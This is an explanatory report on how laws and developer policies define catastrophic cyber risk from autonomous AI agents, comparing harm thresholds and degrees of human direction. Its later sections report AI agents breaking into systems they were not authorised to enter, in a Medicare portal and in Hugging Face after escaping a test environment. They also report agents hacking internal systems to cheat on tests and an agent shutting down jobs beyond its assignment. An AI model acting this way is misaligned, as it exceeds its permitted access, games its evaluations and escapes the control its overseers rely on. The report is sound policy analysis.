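# Catastrophic cyber risk from autonomous AI agents: how it is defined and where it begins

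## What the category covers

Catastrophic cyber risk from autonomous AI agents is the possibility that an AI system, working with little or no human direction, attacks computer systems and so causes death, injury or financial loss on the scale of a disaster. Legislators, AI developers and researchers now treat it as a separate category of risk, alongside AI-assisted biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but they differ on where it begins. Some define it by a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss, and others by the AI model's level of capability, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

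### Flaws, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. A front-door lock has a similar flaw if it springs open when someone lifts the handle and pushes. The exploit is the technique of lifting and pushing, once it works reliably. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the lock's maker doesn't know about it or hasn't fixed it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix the flaw.

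A real zero-day can look just as ordinary. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular's account of its tests on an OpenAI model, describes a modern phone on which an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. The phone already had every available update. The model found the flaw and worked out how to exploit it.

Many break-ins don't need such ingenuity. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

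An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. A chatbot asked for a train to Leeds lists some departures, while an agent compares the fares, picks a seat, pays, and puts the journey in the calendar. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it takes such steps without a person choosing or approving them. An agent that asks permission before paying is less autonomous than one that pays without asking. Because a person can let an agent compare fares freely but require approval for every payment, calling it "autonomous" leaves unclear which steps it can take alone.

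### Hazard, incident and risk

A hazard is anything that could do harm. An incident is an event in which something went wrong. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For example, an icy doorstep is a hazard, and the postman's fall is an incident. The risk is the chance that somebody falls this winter, combined with how badly the fall would hurt them. A model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities is a hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. How much risk it carries depends on who can access it, what safeguards surround it, and how well the likely targets defend themselves.

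A definition of catastrophic risk has to consider severity separately from likelihood, because two risks with the same expected loss can differ greatly in severity. A 1% chance each year of losing $2 billion and a 50% chance each year of losing $40 million both have an expected loss of $20 million a year, but only the $2 billion loss could ruin a region's health service.

Much of the published work on AI and cyberattacks measures only hazard. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that many of the limits developers have set rest entirely on tests of skill or on narrow scenarios, and are only weakly connected to evidence. Developers have a practical reason for setting limits this way, since a laboratory can test a model's skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report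 from an industry association, acknowledges that a limit stated as a risk comes nearest to what people care about, but says such limits are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain.

### Four questions and a hospital

Suppose that an agent disables the computer systems of all twelve hospitals in a region. Nurses go back to paper, laboratories cannot send out results, and ambulances drive an hour further to reach a working emergency department. Technicians need nine days to restore everything. Forty patients die who would probably have lived, and the hospitals put their losses at $700 million. (The case is invented.)

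The facts so far do not determine whether this is a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI agent. A definition has to specify how much harm is enough, whose act the attack must be, how the harm must come about, and how much the AI must contribute to causing it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A hospital attack that caused forty deaths and $700 million in damage would fall short on both counts. If the delay in care also left eleven patients seriously injured, the attack would meet the threshold, even though nothing about the agent had changed. The death count is also uncertain. Hospital patients are already ill, so the figure of forty would most likely come from a statistician who compared deaths during the outage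 with deaths in an ordinary fortnight, and nobody could identify all forty people. A definition that requires each death to be traced to the attack would count fewer.

The same deaths could result from different degrees of human involvement. A criminal gang might have chosen the hospitals and approved every break-in in advance. The agent was then a powerful tool, and the case is misuse, which means harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Alternatively, a gang member might have typed a one-sentence instruction, gone to bed, and woken to find the region's hospitals down. Or a company with no criminal intent might have been testing the agent on a simulated hospital network when it got out of the simulation and into a real network.

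Incidents resembling each end of this range have already happened, but with far less harm. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe an espionage campaign that their employer, Anthropic, disrupted in 2025. The attackers set the strategy and directed the final removal of data, while Anthropic's Claude Code did much of the work in between, choosing what to probe next without waiting for an operator. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case at the other end. In July 2026, agents that the institute was testing in a routine evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval.

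Which remedy could have worked also depends on whether a person or the agent itself initiated the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes separate plans for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions of its own. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests helps in the first case but does little about an agent that acts without such a request.

The route is the chain of events that leads from the agent's actions to the harm. If all twelve hospitals buy their records software from one supplier, the agent could use a single flaw to bring them all down on the same night. Or it could break into them separately, one a month for a year, causing three or four deaths each time. The total number of deaths is the same, but a definition that requires a *single* incident includes the shared-supplier attack and may well exclude the year of smaller ones. The agent could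 also cause the deaths without attacking a hospital, by cutting the region's electricity for longer than the emergency generators can run.

The way an agent causes harm also distinguishes cyber catastrophes from other AI catastrophes. An agent that fills the same hospital wards by helping someone make a pathogen has not carried out a cyberattack. An agent that evades its developer's control and then attacks the hospitals' computer systems could be classified under "cyber" or under "loss of control", where people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Authorities counting catastrophes could therefore file the same event under different headings or count it twice.

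Causal contribution is the hardest of the four to pin down. The natural test is what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the gang used a published exploit for an old flaw that the hospitals had never fixed. If the gang, working by hand, could have reached only one hospital before the others secured their systems, the agent's contribution was the other eleven, even though it used no new technique. If the gang could have hired a human contractor to hit all twelve just as fast, the agent contributed little or nothing, even though it performed every step. People often confuse autonomy with contribution, but an agent can be highly autonomous and contribute little.

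Recent attacks raise this difficulty. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026. The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. AI gave the attackers speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. That contribution is small if judged by the novelty of the methods, but may be large if judged by the number of victims. Developers use "uplift" to mean how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and their policies variously require it to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" remains ambiguous and that each company has to use its own judgement.

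### What agents can do in late 2026

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network had taken five months to build, and the fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. As recently as April, the notable result was that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The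 conditions in the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker: the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A hospital with staff monitoring its network around the clock would be a harder target in that respect, but one full of machines that nobody has updated for years would probably be easier.

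Agents can also find new flaws in software that is in everyday use. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges that Irregular set on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. During the tests, Astra found and exploited zero-days in a widely used database system and a common web browser. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one that its owners have patched and protected to a high standard. OpenAI reports that its own expert-led tests of Astra produced a complete takeover of a hardened browser and, separately, full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The results may differ because the targets did, and the industry has no settled standard for what counts as "hardened". Defenders benefit from the same skills. The Linux kernel project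 patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to remarks by the head of the NCSC previewed in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

### What hangs on the definition

In this field, the definition of catastrophe determines when legal duties and company procedures apply, so changing its wording changes what developers do.

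SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise its assessments when it releases a new model. The law doesn't require these assessments for harms outside its definition of catastrophic risk, even if they are serious.

What developers must report also depends on the definition, including whether an attack counts as the act of a person or of the agent. The California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours where it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the hospital example, if the gang ran the attack and forty people died, the toll would be below California's catastrophic threshold of 51 casualties,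 and on a plain reading the developer may have nothing to report. If the agent had slipped out of control, one injured patient would be enough to require a report, because the law lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a reportable incident with no minimum number of victims.

OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber skill at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards even during development. It had by then delayed parts of the model's development and its release for several weeks, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists further measures, such as stricter isolation of the model inside the company and monitoring of everything it does there, including its written reasoning. OpenAI took these steps because of what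 it judged the model capable of, without waiting for an attack to cause serious harm.

OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A definition that is too broad keeps the people who repair flaws from using a model to find them. If the definition is too narrow, a developer may release a dangerous model with only ordinary precautions.

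## How much harm counts as catastrophic

A harm floor is the smallest amount of death, injury or damage that a definition counts as catastrophic. The floors in laws and company policies range from 51 casualties to several thousand. Academic writers on global catastrophes set floors as high as the millions, and some important texts give no number.

### The floors side by side

US state law sets the lowest thresholds. California's legislature first tried to set one in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but did not specify a number of casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which is less strict, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier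 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

New York first set its own floor, then adopted California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set the floor at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 they replaced its definition with California's and removed the ban on release, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same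 floor as SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different concept, "systemic risk", and sets no numerical threshold for it. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, singles out four such risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the Code, lists them as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A minimum death toll would fit the EU's concept badly, because harmful manipulation, such as a campaign to swing an election, could be a systemic risk without killing anyone or breaking anything.

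The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives no figure. Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole use a much higher threshold. In their edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They deliberately leave the threshold between those levels vague.

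| Text | Status | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Vetoed, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage, rising with inflation | No, a series of cyberattacks counts |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Replaced, March 2026 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Not required |
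| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code | No number | No number | Not required |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Compliance document | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
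| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Company policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not required |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | No number | No number | Not required |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Academic definition | 10 million dead is enough, 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough, $10 billion is not | Not specified |

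If the deaths in one incident exceed a high floor, they also exceed any lower one, but this can fail for money because the floors count different kinds of loss. Suppose an agent freezes a country's payment systems for three weeks. Shops cannot sell, wages arrive late, and the economy loses $300 billion, but no machine breaks and no money vanishes from anyone's account. This is severe harm under OpenAI's policy, which counts economic damage. SB 53 counts damage to property, so if lost trade isn't property, the same event could fall short of its floor, even though that floor is at least two hundred times lower.

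Each floor also implies a dollar amount per casualty. SB 53's floor of 50 casualties or $1 billion works out to $20 million per casualty. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean as little as 2,000 people and $200 billion, its figure is $100 million. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures give $1 million. These ratios may be unintended, but they matter for cyberattacks, which usually cause far more financial loss than loss of life. On these figures, OpenAI's financial floor is five times as high as SB 53's, relative to the number of casualties each requires.

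### SB 53, phrase by phrase

New York has copied SB 53's definition and OpenAI has built a compliance document around it, so its exact wording matters beyond California. AGORA's copy of the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the law's threshold. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of several things the law lists.

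The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk," so a developer can have duties under it before anyone is hurt. In negligence law, "foreseeable" covers whatever a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, even if it has never happened. "Material" is harder to apply. It ordinarily means large enough to matter to a decision, and the act doesn't specify a probability. If a model had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, a developer could call the risk immaterial because the disaster is so unlikely, while a regulator could call it material because the expected toll is two deaths a year and the worst case is very bad. The developer makes this judgment first, because SB 53 requires every large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to define its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could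 pose a catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. SB 53 requires only that the model **materially contribute** to the harm, so it need not be the main cause. An attack would not fall outside the definition just because a hospital had failed to update its software. Under the first RAISE Act, harm that a person inflicted with a model's help counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act does not include this stricter test, but a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible.

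One of SB 53's exclusions covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm. This is directly relevant to agents, which always combine a model with other software. If an agent merely launches a criminal's ready-made malware at a set time, the developer could argue that the model's contribution was not material, because a simple scheduling program could have done the same.

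The final act counts only harm from a "single incident" and doesn't define "incident". The July 2025 draft was broader and covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Suppose that one gang's agent extorts $4 million from each of 300 companies over a summer, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July wording, that was plainly one scheme. Under the final wording, it looks like 300 incidents, each causing 1/250 of the required damage, unless a court decides that the whole campaign was one incident. SB 1047 had avoided this problem by counting a "series of cyberattacks", and an earlier draft of that bill counted damage from "multiple related incidents" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

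This change narrows the law more for cyberattacks than for weapons. Releasing a pathogen naturally counts as one incident no matter how many people fall ill, but an agent can repeat the same break-in against hundreds of separate victims.

**The listed conduct.** The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
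- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that only assists people can therefore fall under the weapons clause but not the cyber clause. Under the final text, a model that helps a team make a nerve agent is covered, but one that helps the team attack a power grid is not, however many people die. The July draft had covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight. SB 53 does cover more targets than SB 1047, whose cyber clause was limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water. SB 53 has no such limit, so an attack on a supermarket chain could qualify.

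SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size). Another company's chatbot doesn't count as such a source. This exclusion probably covers little of the harm that agents could do. An agent that breaks into a hospital with a published exploit causes harm by running the exploit, even if anyone could have read how to do it. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A lawful US military operation that used a frontier model to shut down another country's hospitals would fall outside the definition whatever its toll. The exemption would not cover the same operation by a foreign government.

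### Whether lost business and lost data are property

Between July and September 2025, legislators narrowed SB 53 in most respects. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they met opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. But they widened the bill's scope by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

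The clause about money also changed, from "damage to rights in money or property" in the July draft to "damage to, or loss of, property" in the final act, which defines property as "tangible or intangible". This may matter more for cyberattacks than the casualty figure does, because an attack on computers often leaves the buildings and machines intact.

There is a good case for counting destroyed data as property damage. Trade secrets and copyright in software are standard examples of intangible property, and wiping a company's only copy of a database is a loss in the ordinary sense. That loss can be hard to price. A company that can restore everything from a backup loses only the cost of the restoration, but one without a backup loses whatever the records were worth, and there is no open market for something like twenty years of patient histories. The case for counting copied data is weaker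 because the owner still has it, although a trade secret can lose its value once a rival has read it. When a clinic's patient list leaks, most of the harm falls on the patients, and it isn't obvious that their privacy is anyone's property.

It is less clear that lost business counts. Lawyers usually class lost income as economic loss, which they treat separately from property damage. The phrase in the July draft was arguably broader, because a firm's right to payment under a signed contract is a right in money. But it would not clearly have covered sales that a shop only hoped to make.

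Two provisions support a broader reading of the final text. Under the act, courts must interpret it liberally to serve its purposes. The act also says that a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, doesn't count as damage to or loss of property. The legislature would hardly have needed this exclusion if purely financial losses never counted. But legislatures often add exclusions out of caution, and the September analysis lists this one among the changes made for opponents. The narrower reading seems more likely for ordinary lost sales, though a court could interpret the wording differently.

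The answer can greatly change the total loss. Suppose the attack on the twelve hospitals had cost $1.4 billion instead of $700 million, with $300 million spent on new machines and rebuilt records and the rest lost through cancelled operations. The attack would exceed the $1 billion floor by $400 million if the cancelled operations counted, and fall short of it by $700 million if they did not.

Legislators also took property damage out of another part of the act. In the July draft, a loss of control that damaged only property was a reportable incident. The final version requires a death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the incident would be reportable as a loss of control under the July draft but not under the final version.

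SB 53 also has no provision for updating its $1 billion floor. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figure each year with inflation. At 3% inflation, SB 53's fixed $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. California's Department of Technology has to review the act's definitions of who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

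### Why developers keep two definitions

OpenAI uses two thresholds, one of 50 deaths and one of thousands. The lower one appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish as a large developer. The wording is close to the law's but mentions only fatalities, not serious injuries. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the figure only as an example of what its definition includes, and the statutory threshold applies to OpenAI regardless.

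OpenAI explains there that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because that policy is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices. When OpenAI (2026) announced the compliance document on 28 May, it said the older policy "remains the foundation" of its approach. The framework's higher floor may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the policy. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using it to classify its Astra model.

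Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice requires, even where that differs from the law.

SB 53 gives both companies a practical reason to keep their legal frameworks separate from their own policies. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the act, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that used its own policy as the legal framework would make the policy's ambitious commitments legally enforceable, which would give it a reason to make fewer of them. With two documents, the company can keep the binding one close to the statute and experiment more freely in the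 other. But the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

A high floor alone would not satisfy SB 53, because a framework that covered only attacks killing thousands of people would leave out an attack that killed 300, which the law requires the company to consider.

Readers can wrongly assume that "catastrophic" in one document and "severe" in another mean the same level of harm. A company could truthfully report that a model poses little risk of severe harm under the company's own policy, even though the model poses a catastrophic risk under California's definition. Anyone comparing such statements has to check the minimum level of harm each one uses.

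SB 53 contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The one in its whistleblower chapter sets the same minimum harm but covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An employee responsible for assessing these risks can therefore report concerns, with legal protection, about a model too small for the company's published framework to cover.

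### The case for a low floor and the case for a high one

The best argument for a low floor is that it gives early warning. Moderate disasters are more common than enormous ones, so regulators can learn from them before an enormous one happens. As an illustration, if each doubling in the size of a loss halved how often losses at least that large occur, losses above $1 billion would be 200 times as frequent as losses above $200 billion. A regulator that heard only about the largest might hear nothing for decades. The findings in SB 53 similarly cite the need to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

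An incident report triggered by 51 casualties comes rather late. Unless the agent has slipped out of control, an attack generally becomes reportable only above the floor, and by then it will be widely known. The act's earlier warnings come from the risk assessments that developers must carry out beforehand, and from a type of reportable incident that requires no injury. In that type, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July draft would have given more warning, because it made any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) reportable. The final text requires a report only once the access has led to a death or bodily injury.

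Supporters of a low floor can also argue that it is easier to enforce, partly because it is easier to show that a smaller harm was "foreseeable". A developer that ignored the possibility of a $200 billion attack can say that nobody has ever seen one, but cyberattacks have already caused losses of $1 billion. Part of the advantage comes only from using an exact number, which a high floor can do too. A regulator can establish that 51 people died more easily than it can establish that "mass casualties" occurred, but a floor of 5,000 deaths would be just as precise.

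One argument for a high floor is that testers and security specialists have limited time. A team that must examine every route to a billion-dollar loss has less time for the few that could leave a whole country without power. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Another argument is that the word "catastrophic" may stop alarming people if officials use it for both fifty-one casualties and Bostrom and Ćirković's ten million deaths. One bad coach crash could cause the first, and the second is about 200,000 times as many.

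A company with a high floor can still act before thousands of people die, because the floor applies to harms the company foresees, as OpenAI's delay of Astra showed. The more serious objection to a high floor is that a company may neglect harms below it. OpenAI answers that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. That may well be true, but protection against those harms would then depend on rules other than the definition of severe harm.

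How low the floor can reasonably be also depends on the legal consequences of crossing it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under such a ban, a low floor could keep a useful model off the market because of a disputed estimate. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act mainly require developers to assess, publish and report, so a false alarm does much less harm. On that reasoning, a floor of 50 people is defensible for a duty to disclose, but a duty to stop development would need either a higher floor or much better evidence that the harm was likely.

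An autonomous attack that would kill 400 people is above the death threshold in California and New York law but below the one in OpenAI's own policy. Neither state's law directly forbids releasing a model that poses such a risk. In its compliance document, OpenAI commits to holding a model back if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and California's SB 53 makes that commitment enforceable. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and California can fine it at most $1 million per violation.

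## When an attack counts as the agent's own

An attack that kills 400 people is well above the death threshold in California's SB 53, but the law's cyber clause also requires the model to have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang member approved every break-in, the attack may fall outside the clause.

Whether an attack counts as the agent's own depends much more on which decisions the agent made than on how much of the work it did. Someone or something must decide whether to attack, whom to attack, how to do it and when to stop. A person who decides everything except how to do it still controls the attack, even if the agent ran every command.

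### Directed, delegated and unrequested attacks

In the directed version of the hospital attack, a person uses the agent as a tool and approves each step. In the delegated version, a person gives only a goal, and the agent does the rest, including choosing which hospital to hit first and what to do if a defender notices. In the unrequested version, nobody asks for the harm, and the agent attacks while carrying out some other task.

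Directed and delegated attacks are misuse, but an unrequested attack isn't, although the people who set the task may have been careless. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers have focused too much on misuse and should pay more attention to what a capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. In one of their examples, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to end a single evaluation job but shut down several.

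If a hospital gives an agent permission to delete old files and it deletes the wrong ones, that is closer to an accident than an attack. An agent commits an attack when it breaks into a system it has no permission to enter, or deliberately deceives someone to achieve its goal.

Some attacks are partly delegated and partly the agent's own. If the gang asks for one hospital's records and the agent disables all twelve hospitals, the gang delegated the first break-in but not the other eleven. Classifying each harm separately makes more sense than putting one label on the whole job.

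### Which attacks each definition covers

SB 53's cyber clause applies only to attacks carried out with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. It therefore excludes an attack that a person closely directs. It covers a delegated attack if the person actually leaves the agent to carry it out alone, and an unrequested attack if nobody was effectively watching. The act's clause on evading control has no oversight condition, so it could cover an agent that breaks free while its developer watches but cannot stop it, even if lawyers disagreed about whether the cyber clause applied.

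The cyber clause doesn't specify whose oversight counts. A criminal who checks an agent's every move is supervising it, even though "human oversight" usually suggests a responsible person who would step in to prevent harm. On a plain reading, then, the clause doesn't cover an attack that a criminal supervises this closely. A court could avoid this odd result by deciding that only oversight meant to prevent harm is "meaningful", and the act's instruction to interpret it liberally would support that decision. But legislators removed earlier wording that covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, which favors the plain reading, and a court seems more likely to adopt it.

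OpenAI's policy tests what a model can do. In the wording that Jackson and colleagues reproduce, a model is at the "Critical" level if it can develop certain zero-day exploits "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high-level desired goal". A model that can do either on its own reaches this level even if every user supervises it closely. The second phrase almost defines a delegated attack, but the policy's wording doesn't distinguish a model that attacks only on request from one that sometimes attacks without being asked.

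The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' cyber thresholds are mostly based on either significant help for people with little expertise or the ability to carry out an end-to-end attack without human intervention. These thresholds cover a novice who directs an agent and anyone who delegates an attack to one, but not a skilled attacker who directs an agent closely. The Forum acknowledges that company policies generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm.

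| Definition | Directed attack | Delegated attack | Unrequested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, cyber clause | Probably not covered | Covered if nobody meaningfully supervises | Covered if nobody meaningfully supervises |
| SB 53, control clause | Not covered | Covered only if the agent also evades control | Covered if the agent evades control |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Covered only if the model could also do it alone | Ability covered | Ability covered, tendency not |
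| Frontier Model Forum, help for non-experts | Covered if the attacker is a novice | Covered if the attacker is a novice | Not covered |
| Frontier Model Forum, autonomous attack | Not covered | Ability covered | Ability covered, tendency not |

### The definitions applied to real events

A Chinese state-sponsored group ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its targets included government agencies and technology companies, and the harm was stolen information. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations. Humans controlled the strategy and the final removal of data.

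That figure does not measure how important each action was. If the campaign took 1,000 actions and the AI performed 850 of them, the other 150 might have been routine chores, or they might have included every decision about whom to attack and what to steal. People apparently kept some of the important decisions and delegated most of the rest, so the attack probably falls outside SB 53's cyber clause. It also fits the Frontier Model Forum's two categories poorly, since the attackers were not novices and the AI did not work entirely alone. However, the Forum reports that some companies' thresholds cover attacks that are "mostly" automated, and the campaign could count under those.

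Jackson and colleagues contrast the espionage campaign with a case from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. They say people were heavily involved in directing that attack, but also that the criminal gave the agent some preferences and a cover story, then watched while it broke into networks, took data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. By that account, the criminal delegated at least as much to the agent as the spies did. Without a record of who approved what, it is hard to say which attack was more autonomous.

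In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent tried to get non-public medical data from a government institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

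This is the clearest unrequested attack of the four, because nobody had asked for an attack of any kind. The agent decided that the task justified seeking data it had no right to, and chose the second target after the first resisted. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, or that it had deleted anything. The political effects were larger. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported the prime minister's "extreme concern", and the government set up a taskforce. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

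**Hugging Face.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, did have instructions to attack something. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, says OpenAI had given several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, a benchmark to measure their maximum cyber skill. The test was supposed to stay in a controlled environment, but over a weekend in July 2026, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

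Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agent was its own, according to ORX News' *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing*. The known harm was unauthorised access. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that accounts on four other public services were also affected. OpenAI's report, summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), found that more than one agent took part and that some of OpenAI's agents had also hacked parts of its internal systems to cheat on tests or move around more freely.

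OpenAI had asked for an attack, but not on Hugging Face, so this one was unrequested. SB 53's control clause also fits well, because some of the agents had escaped from restricted testing environments.

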